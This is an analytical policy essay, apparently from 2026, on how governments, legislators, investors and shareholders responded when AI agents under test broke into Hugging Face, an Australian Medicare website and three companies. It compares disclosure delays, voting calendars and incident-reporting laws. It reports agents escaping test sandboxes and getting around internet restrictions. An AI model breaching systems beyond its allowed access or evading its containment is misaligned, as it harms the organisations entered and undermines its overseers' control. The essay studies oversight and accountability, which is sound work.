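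The United States and China took almost three years to agree on an emergency channel for AI. They first held high-level talks on AI dangers in California in 2023. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, both sides agreed to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Officials were discussing an emergency channel by May and agreed on one in September. The sudden advance in AI thus moved the talks further in a few months than diplomats had in the previous year.

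The US and China had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but had not settled how it would work. The White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and probably hire technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger for an alert.

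Governments have set up a warning system within months of a disaster. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation two days later. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention that requires members to report such accidents at once, and it came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. Other countries could detect the Chernobyl accident because its radiation crossed borders, but a government might never learn of a dangerous AI model in another country unless someone there reported it.

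It is doubtful whether the promised November exchange took place as planned. Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by late November. The presidents' conversation may count as the exchange, but it is weak evidence that officials had worked out how to report an incident.

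Even if the channel worked, it would provide only part of what accountability requires. It could shorten the detection lag for one foreign government, but that government would still have to decide what to do and might not tell the public. Neither side could use the channel to punish the other. Relations were also tense. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

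The presidents met in May, September and November, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That gives them many more chances to act than a review every five years would. But the meetings depend heavily on two men who currently want to get along, and the September announcement set no schedule for their successors. NPT members, by contrast, met again in 2022 and 2026 even though the previous conference had failed each time.

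## How each channel responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each admitted that AI agents under test had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The known damage was small and most of the important dates are public, so the incidents show how long voters, shareholders, investors and governments take to react to a real warning about advanced AI.

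### Three incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. On 16 July it disclosed the attack and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know then who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

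OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe. After an internal alert on 19 July, it found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

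The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a Medicare statistics website and read non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament on 23 November. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and began work on the email almost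 36 hours after it arrived.

In the third incident, in May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies while Irregular, an Israeli security firm, was testing it. Irregular told Google at the end of July, and Google decided it did not have to tell the public because the model had done no damage (The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026)). Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

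| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare website | Google's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June | May |
| Developer finds out | 20 July | By 12 August | End of July |
| Victim learns whose AI it was | 20 or 21 July | 10 September | Google has given no date |
| Public learns whose AI it was | 21 July | About 23 September | 18 September |
| Victim's first response | Stops the attack and reports it by 16 July | Takes the website offline on 15 September | Unknown |
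| First official questions to the developer | By 3 August, from Congress | 16 September, from Australia's signals intelligence agency | None known |

### The responses in order

The next table gives the number of days from 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It includes later events partly caused by other incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days since 21 July |
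|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces tighter controls on its research systems | 0 |
| 3 August | Leaders of a House subcommittee announce that they have asked OpenAI for a briefing | 13 |
| 10 August | Dozens of members of Congress ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information | 20 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 28 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | 36 |
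| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some of its riskier training | 41 |
| 9 September | Two senators write to OpenAI, and one of them opens an investigation | 50 |
| 14 September | AI shares fall after industry leaders call for a slowdown | 55 |
| 24 September | Australia sets up a taskforce | 65 |
| 25 September | OpenAI has announced a second, wider pause | 66 |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 70 |
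| 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission official confirms an investigation of AI companies | 71 |
| 3 November | Americans vote in the midterm elections | 105 |

The companies acted first because they did not need anyone's permission. In its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that the new controls would slow its research. A week later it said it had deactivated the unreleased model involved and barred its researchers from using it. The August pause covered the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) that prepares its newest models for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

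OpenAI's second pause may have come much faster than its first. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, and that OpenAI had disclosed this and paused other work with its most capable models by 25 September. By that account, OpenAI detected, disclosed and responded to the incident within five days, compared with 38 days between the Hugging Face attack and the first pause. The Associated Press instead linked the second pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

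Outsiders may have prompted these pauses, but they could not order one or decide when it ended. The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI, which asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions. In a letter to Sam Altman, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) objected to reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

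Members of Congress can write to a company on any day, but getting useful answers took longer. The 10 August letter, which the Democratic congressman Greg Casar organised, asked OpenAI to release its logs. The company replied three weeks later without them, and Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient". The Senate letters then gave OpenAI another two to three weeks, with deadlines of 24 September from Blumenthal and 1 October from the Republican Josh Hawley, who asked 16 questions (TechSpot).

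Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his investigation 50 days after OpenAI's admission. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, he cited "new, disturbing evidence" and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) connects the investigation to public warnings by several AI researchers that week. He may not have acted until he had seen both the evidence and the warnings.

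The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed its investigation to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. If so, the incidents cannot have caused it, though they may have widened it. The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors. Courts cannot enforce the accord, so the official response, which took ten weeks, added no legal duty.

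Voters in November decided mainly on other issues. The election's clearest connection to the incidents is the winning Democrats' agenda, which includes examining how AI companies disclose safety failures. House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. According to Lau and colleagues, it will quickly investigate the causes of future AI failures and advise Congress on a response. The caucus could help Congress understand an incident sooner, but it would still have to persuade a committee to use its legal powers.

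Shareholder votes and treaty reviews produced no response. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders that summer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, usually holds its annual meeting in June, and Google learned of the breaches after that. Australia had no treaty procedure to use against an American company whose agent had entered a government system. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to Altman and announced the breach in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly.

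The Australian government acted quickly once it knew of the breach, and Services Australia took the website offline five days after OpenAI's email. The taskforce is reviewing the rules on incident reporting and whether OpenAI broke the law, though government sources thought a breach of the law unlikely (The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*). In September ministers planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year and pass it early in 2027. They already wanted such a law before the incident, so the incident may have strengthened the bill without speeding it up.

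### How investors reacted

OpenAI was not listed in July, so it had no public share price that could directly measure investors' opinion of it. The closest listed company was JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited to leave their test environment. JFrog's shares were down 7% on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission, according to MarketBeat's *JFrog (NASDAQ:FROG) Shares Down 7%*.

That fall is poor evidence that investors reacted. MarketBeat's automated report gives no cause, and only about a third of the usual daily number of shares had been traded by midday. OpenAI had also not yet named the software on 21 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that it was confirmed as JFrog's product on 28 July.

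Investors reacted much more clearly on Monday 14 September. On the Saturday, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, gives the closing figures:

- Nvidia fell 3.4%.
- SpaceX fell 2%.
- SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo.
- The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell only 0.5%.

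Investors had known about the Hugging Face attack for almost two months by then. They were reacting to the proposed remedy, which threatened the sales of companies that supply AI developers. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the same day. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) suggests that investors thought these companies could profit from spending less on AI. The reaction therefore put pressure on chipmakers and OpenAI's backers, but gave the largest technology companies a reason to welcome a slowdown.

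Other news makes even this reaction hard to interpret. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which delayed a large payout for SoftBank. Oil prices jumped that morning, and the yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%. Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) recorded a 5.1% fall in an index of chip companies in early trading, so some of the day's headlines overstated the final fall. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November, after it had disclosed its own breaches on 30 July.

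### Which delay was longest

Late disclosure may explain the slow responses. Australia's government, for example, heard about its own breach 84 days after it happened. A developer can disclose late because it does not know what its agents did or because it chooses not to say. The table separates these two reasons and follows each case until early December.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare website | Google's test |
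|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until the developer knew | 9 days | Up to 55 days | Two to three months |
| From then until the public knew | 1 day | About 42 days | About 7 weeks |
| Total until the public knew | 10 days | About 97 days | 110 to 140 days |
| From then until the first public inquiry | 13 days | About 1 day | None known |
| From then until a new law bound the developer | None after about 19 weeks | None after about 10 weeks | None after 11 weeks |

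In all three cases, the longest delay before the public knew was the time the developer took to notice the incident. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach weeks after its agents had left the website, and Google learned about its model from a contractor. OpenAI may have noticed the breach before 12 August, in which case it kept quiet for longer than the table shows.

By catching the third breach, Hugging Face probably did more to reveal these incidents than the developers' own monitoring did. The developers may have found the two older breaches only because of it. Irregular told Google about its tests after learning of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach during the wider review that followed.

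OpenAI and the Australian government were each responsible for part of the 42 days in which the public did not know about the Medicare breach. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government then took about 13 days to tell the public. An official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI's new reporting framework, published on 16 September, described six other incidents but not this one.

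Earlier disclosure would have helped most with repairs. The Medicare website stayed online for 89 days after the breach, and for 84 of those days the agency did not know about the breach. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and officials had acted as quickly as they did, they would have closed the site four weeks sooner.

Disclosure also determined who had to answer questions. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected companies in late July about the problem with its tests. Anthropic made its breaches public within days, and Casar sent it a letter on 10 August. Google said nothing publicly and did not receive that letter. Anthropic might have faced more questions anyway, since Google's model stopped when it recognised a real company and Anthropic's did not, but members of Congress could not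 have questioned Google about breaches they had not heard of.

For scheduled votes, earlier disclosure would have made little difference. If Alphabet keeps to its usual calendar, shareholders can vote on a proposal about the Gemini breaches in June 2027 at the earliest. Announcing the breaches on the day they happened would not have allowed an earlier vote, because the deadline for proposals to the 2026 meeting had passed months before. OpenAI's disclosures could not change the date of the election, 3 November. Late disclosure delays a scheduled vote on an issue only if it misses a deadline that earlier disclosure would have met, and none of these disclosures did.

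Late disclosure explains even less of the wait for binding rules. The public learned within 10 days who had attacked Hugging Face, but no new law bound OpenAI in the next four and a half months. The first admission may have contained too little for Congress to act on. OpenAI took 36 days to publish its full account, and Hawley opened his investigation two weeks after that. Faster disclosure might therefore have brought the Senate inquiry forward by several weeks, but a bill would still have needed a president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

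Late disclosure was the main cause of delay in repairing the Medicare website, and probably the main reason Google escaped questions. It was not the main cause of delay in the Hugging Face case after 21 July, or in any response that needed a vote. A rule requiring developers to report quickly would remove only the time they spend deciding whether to disclose an incident. Better monitoring would be needed to shorten the longer period before they know about it.

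### Why an emergency could go differently

Low stakes probably slowed some of these responses. Services Australia rated the breach's impact "low", and the prime minister's office heard of it from the responsible minister's staff nine days after OpenAI's email. Someone might have called the prime minister the same night if patients had lost access to treatment. Congress might also have moved faster with higher stakes, as it did in the 2008 bank rescue.

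Other features of the incidents made the responses faster than they might be in a crisis. The agents' developers eventually admitted what had happened, gave investigators access and stopped some of their own work. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Nobody involved was trying to take or keep power, so nobody had a strong reason to destroy records, threaten officials or ignore an inquiry. A developer that intended the breach could have delayed every step that depended on its cooperation.

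The election also came unusually soon. Americans voted 105 days after OpenAI's admission, but if the attack had happened just after the midterms, they would have waited almost two years for the next congressional election. The three incidents are not independent tests, because they overlapped and two involved the same company. All three were also found and made public, while any that remain undiscovered have longer detection lags. Leaving those out makes the average response look faster than it is.

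## Which channels can act within one month, one year or five years

By luck, the November election came soon after the Hugging Face attack. A simple formula averages over possible timings to estimate the chance that a scheduled vote or meeting comes in time.

### A formula for scheduled votes

Suppose a window of X months opens at a random point between two votes. The earliest vote that outsiders can use comes D + L months after the window opens, once the detection lag and the lead time have passed. The latest comes E months before the window closes, which leaves time for the execution lag. Between those two limits lie X − D − L − E months. If votes come every I months, the chance that one falls between the limits is

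P = (X − D − L − E) / I

A negative result counts as 0, because the lags use up the whole window. A result above 1 counts as 1, because at least one vote is sure to come in time.

The next table contains illustrative values in months, based on the cases in the sections on elections, shareholder votes and treaty reviews. For elections, E also includes the time Congress spends deciding.

| Channel | Interval (I) | Detection lag (D) | Lead time (L) | Execution lag (E) |
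|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House elections | 24 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Annual shareholder meetings | 12 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Treaty review conferences | 60 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these values are optimistic about speed. The 14-month figure allows two months for the new Congress to take office and twelve for a law to pass and come into force, four months less than the Take It Down Act took. The zeros in the last column assume that directors and governments carry out a decision at once.

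For annual meetings and a one-year window, the formula gives (12 − 3 − 6 − 0) / 12, or 25%. The results for other windows are below.

| Channel | One month | One year | 18 months | Five years | Shortest window that always contains a useful vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House elections | 0 | 0 | 4% | 100% | 41 months |
| Annual shareholder meetings | 0 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 21 months |
| Treaty review conferences | 0 | 15% | 25% | 95% | 63 months |

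No scheduled vote can help within a month, and most coups and self-coups are over sooner than that. Investors, boards and parliaments can act that quickly because they don't have to wait for a set date, but only if they know about the danger. Bond investors forced Truss and Trump into a first retreat within ten days because both had announced their policies openly. If the policies had taken three months to detect, investors could not have forced a retreat that quickly.

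Elections and shareholder meetings are certain to take place within five years, and a treaty review is almost certain to. That is long enough for voters to respond to gradual erosion of the kind that happened in Hungary, provided that elections still count. Markets also have more power over five years, since a company like Anthropic could survive almost two years without customers but not five.

The formula treats the lags as fixed, but they vary a good deal, so a channel with a long average lag can still sometimes act in time. If the lags for House elections added up to 10 months half the time and 24 months the other half, the average would still be 17 months, but the chance of acting within one year would be 4% instead of 0.

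It also assumes that the window opens at a random time. That is reasonable for a capability jump, whose timing depends on when research succeeds, but not for a power grab, because plotters can choose when to act. The last column of the table is the better guide for a power grab. A group that started just after it became too late for outsiders to use the next House election would have almost 41 months before a new law could bind it.

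### Which delay matters most

For each channel, the next table changes one value at a time and keeps the window at one year.

| Change | US House elections | Annual shareholder meetings | Treaty review conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% | 15% |
| Outsiders learn of the danger at once | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| No lead time | 0 | 75% | 15% |
| Decisions take effect at once | 38% | 25% | 15% |
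| Votes come twice as often | 0 | 50% | 30% |

The main delay differs by channel. For elections, it is the time needed to turn a result into law, so holding them every year would not help within one year. The deadline for proposals causes most of the delay for shareholders, and treaty members wait mainly because conferences are five years apart.

Cutting a month from any one of a channel's lags raises its chance of acting in time by the same amount, which is about 8 percentage points for annual meetings, 4 for House elections and less than 2 for treaty reviews. The chance starts to rise only once the lags total less than the window. With a one-year window, cutting the first five months from the lags for House elections would not raise the chance.

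### The calendar from January 2027

Averages are less useful once we know the dates. Suppose the window opens on 1 January 2027 and outsiders learn of the danger on 1 April.

Alphabet's published deadlines are an example of the schedule shareholders face. The company will accept proposals for its own 2027 proxy statement only until 25 December 2026, a week before this window opens (Alphabet, 2026). Shareholders who campaign at their own expense, or who want to nominate directors, must give notice between 5 February and 7 March 2027. The meeting will probably take place around 5 June. The dates for 2028 below assume that the company keeps the same calendar.

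| Date | Event | Months after the window opens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2026 | Alphabet's deadline for proposals in its proxy statement | Already past |
| 3 January 2027 | The Congress elected in 2026 takes office | 0 |
| 7 March 2027 | Last day to nominate Alphabet directors | 2 |
| Around 5 June 2027 | Alphabet's annual meeting | 5 |
| Around June 2028 | Alphabet's next annual meeting | 17 |
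| 2028 | NPT preparatory meeting in Vienna | 12 to 24 |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential and House elections | 22 |
| January 2030 | A law from the new Congress takes effect, 14 months after the vote | 36 |
| 2031 | NPT review conference in New York | 48 to 60 |

News that broke on 1 April would come too late for the 2027 meeting, so Alphabet's shareholders would have to wait until June 2028. For a window that opens on this date, the chance of a useful meeting within a year falls from 25% to zero, and the chance within 18 months rises from 75% to near-certainty, with only a few weeks to spare. If the news broke in February instead, an investor who could pay for a campaign might still run one in time for the June 2027 meeting.

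The current calendar for shareholder proposals may not last. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), proposed on 16 September 2026, would abolish the federal rule and leave the matter to state law and each company's own rules. A related change would make it less effective for shareholders to campaign for a proposal at their own expense. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026), companies could more easily use the votes that shareholders entrust to them against such a proposal, unless the shareholder ticked a box to prevent it. If the SEC adopts both changes, a shareholder who learns of a danger in April 2027 may have no cheap way to raise it in 2028.

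The window would open two months after an election, which is almost the worst time for voters. Their quickest route would be through the Congress they had just elected. A bill introduced in April 2027 that moved as fast as the Take It Down Act would bind companies in August 2028, three months before Americans next voted. If a veto stopped it, the winners of the 2028 election could not bring a new law into force until about January 2030, on the 14-month assumption. A new president could, however, issue executive orders from 20 January 2029.

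NPT members will not meet for a conference or preparatory session in 2027. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the Netherlands and other countries proposed shortening the cycle, with two preparatory meetings instead of three and the next conference in 2030. They made the proposal only a day before the 2026 conference ended, and it got too little support.

### Votes that come on time and change nothing

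On 5 June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to put AI oversight into the charter of the board's audit committee. Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems weeks earlier, but Google did not yet know about the breaches. SHARE (2026), a Canadian association that campaigns on shareholder issues, had urged investors to support the proposal.

The results are in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). The percentages below leave out abstentions. The last column assumes the founders hold about 52% of the votes and opposed every proposal.

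| Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimated support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| AI oversight by the board | 3.7% | 8% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 19% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.3% | 26% |
| One vote for every share | 31.2% | 65% |

The founders' extra votes probably defeated the proposal for equal voting rights, but they did not decide the AI proposals, which most other investors also rejected. Some of these investors may have thought the board already dealt with AI adequately, or disliked the wording. Whatever their reasons, an earlier deadline or more frequent meetings would not have changed the result on the AI proposals.

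The 2026 NPT conference also took place on time but ended without a decision. Its president produced four drafts in four weeks. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft mentioned keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the fourth did not. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process. Russia and China objected, so members did not agree on those either.

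Four of the eleven review conferences since 1975 have produced a full review document. If future conferences did so at the same rate, the chance of a useful conference within five years would fall from 95% to about 35%, and within one year from 15% to about 5%. Even these figures are generous, because the document would not be binding. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) concludes that review conferences cannot be the main place for settling active crises.

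### Restraint before the vote

Even a distant election can have an immediate effect, because someone who expects to be judged in two years may behave better today. All of these estimates leave out that effect, since they count a vote as useful only after it has taken place.

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models when the prospect of re-election restrains a politician. The politician can profit from office by spending too much public money, for example by overpaying contractors who return the favour. Voters set a limit on spending and re-elect him only if he keeps to it. He therefore compares what he would gain by ignoring the limit this term with what he would lose by not having another term, and he discounts that loss because it lies in the future.

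Voters cannot set the limit at zero, because he would then take all he could and leave. If the job pays the same salary as his alternative, the share of the maximum profit that voters have to let him keep is

1 − e^(−rt)

where r is the yearly rate at which he discounts the future and t is the number of years between elections. The table works this out for an ordinary rate of 5% and for a very impatient politician.

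| Years between elections | Share he keeps at 5% | Share he keeps at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 39% |
| 2 | 10% | 63% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 22% | 92% |

With an ordinary discount rate, elections restrain officeholders well even if they are four or five years apart. This is a strong reply to the claim that elections are too slow, at least for everyday abuses of office. More frequent elections would restrain officeholders more, and Barro concluded that voters should review politicians continuously if elections cost nothing. Using rough figures for the cost, he arrived at a term of two to three years.

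The 50% column is closer to what worries people about AI. It describes a politician who sees slightly more than a one-in-three chance each year that his next term will become worthless, perhaps because AI will have changed who holds power. Elections every four years would barely restrain him.

Barro's model also assumes that the officeholder cannot interfere with elections. Suppose instead that he has a chance q of escaping the vote, either because he will have finished before it or because its result won't bind him. He then holds back only if

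gain from the abuse < (1 − q) × e^(−rt) × value of another term

If a leader values another term at 100, elections are four years apart and he discounts at 5% a year, the threat of being voted out outweighs any abuse worth less than 82 to him. If he has a 50% chance of escaping that punishment, the threshold falls to 41, and at 90% it falls to 8. A power grab also makes the gain from abuse much larger, because a leader who succeeds may keep every later term.

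An officeholder in his last term has no re-election to lose. This applies to Trump, who cannot lawfully be elected president again. Barro suggests that parties could solve this by rewarding good behaviour with later appointments, or that a pension could depend on it.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, argued that if an officeholder's last term were known in advance, voters would lose control of him in earlier terms too. They would have no reason to elect him to a term in which they could not control him. He would foresee this and misbehave in the term before, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier term, back to the first. Ferejohn avoids this problem by treating the officeholder as a party that expects to compete indefinitely.

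In Ferejohn's model, voters see only results, which depend on both the politician's effort and his luck. They re-elect him if the results are good enough. He knows his luck before he decides how hard to work. If it is so bad that meeting the voters' standard would take more effort than re-election is worth to him, he makes no effort. In Ferejohn's simplest example, this happens half the time.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, later found a mistake in his solution. Voters do better by starting with a strict standard and relaxing it over time. That may change how often the politician gives up, but the politician still gives up when success takes too much effort. Restraint can therefore disappear after a disaster, when the public needs it most. An incumbent who is sure to lose might even use the remaining time to prevent the election.

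Anthropic's founders cannot lose an ordinary shareholder vote, so the prospect of one should not restrain them much. But the company will need investors' confidence for years to pay for computing power, so its leaders have a reason to avoid a scandal now. That reason would be much weaker for executives who believed their next model would make them too rich or powerful to need investors.

South Korea had punished a president for a coup before Yoon declared martial law. Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1979 and 1980, received a death sentence in 1996. An appeals court reduced it to life in prison, and the government pardoned him in December 1997. The precedent did not stop Yoon, who could have hoped to succeed, or to receive a pardon if he failed. Chun's trial may have deterred other Korean presidents who considered martial law, but there is rarely a record of such decisions.

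## Ways to shorten the response, and what they cost

Some proposals for faster accountability would let outsiders learn of a danger sooner or let officials act on it without a new law. Others would slow AI development to give the existing channels more time. Most would not change when elections and meetings are held.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report serious incidents since January 2026. According to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

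A state official told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's AI law, according to Mission Local. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported.

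Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. When Winshell (2025) compared the bill with California's law in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, it also covered events that had not yet caused harm, but the final version is closer to California's law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

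The Medicare breach shows how much time such deadlines could save. The table counts from 18 June, when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian website, assuming that the company learned of the breach on 12 August and that each rule covered it.

| Rule | Time allowed after the developer finds out | Days from the breach until officials know |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | No limit (OpenAI took 29 days) | 84 |
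| SB 53 | 15 days | 70 |
| EU code, for a cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 60 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 58 |
| Immediate report | None | 55 |

Even the strictest rule would have left officials unaware for almost two months, because OpenAI had not noticed the breach. A deadline could also weaken a company's incentive to look for problems, since the countdown starts only when the company finds one. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring is therefore more useful than a shorter deadline alone.

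A company can also dispute when it found out. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would start its 72-hour period when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

SB 53's reports inform officials but not voters or investors, because the public records act does not cover them and the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, these summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn about a dangerous model from them before its release, but Cal OES has no power to stop a company from using it.

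### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator with permanent access to a company's systems might notice a problem before the company does. Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement for the industry in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic is the nearest thing to a trial, but it depended on the company's invitation and was subject to its redactions. OpenAI set tighter limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure.

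The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years, to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

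The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so the verifier, like a company auditor, would have a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The bill addresses this by letting the government license verifiers and requiring a yearly federal report on their independence. Evaluators also increase the number of people who could leak trade secrets, so the bill lets companies impose security rules on them.

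Under the scheme, verifiers might not begin work until 18 months or more after the bill passed. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a developer would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier received its licence. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that most of the preparation would fall to one newly appointed official.

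### Powers granted in advance

Once officials know of a danger, they can act much faster if a law already lets them. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft three days later under its existing powers. It had the same powers after the first crash, more than four months earlier, but did not ground the aircraft because it judged that pilots could handle the problem.

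Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission order could not stop a company from using an unreleased model for its own research in California.

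These powers are only four months old, so there is little record of how quickly they are used. The Commission's enforcement of its rules for large online platforms is a discouraging precedent. The Commission opened an investigation of Apple in March 2024 and took 13 months to fine the company. It might act sooner against an obvious danger, but the AI Act sets no deadline.

In the United States, two bills would let officials order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The first column is based on the summary from Trahan's office, and the second on Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

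| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
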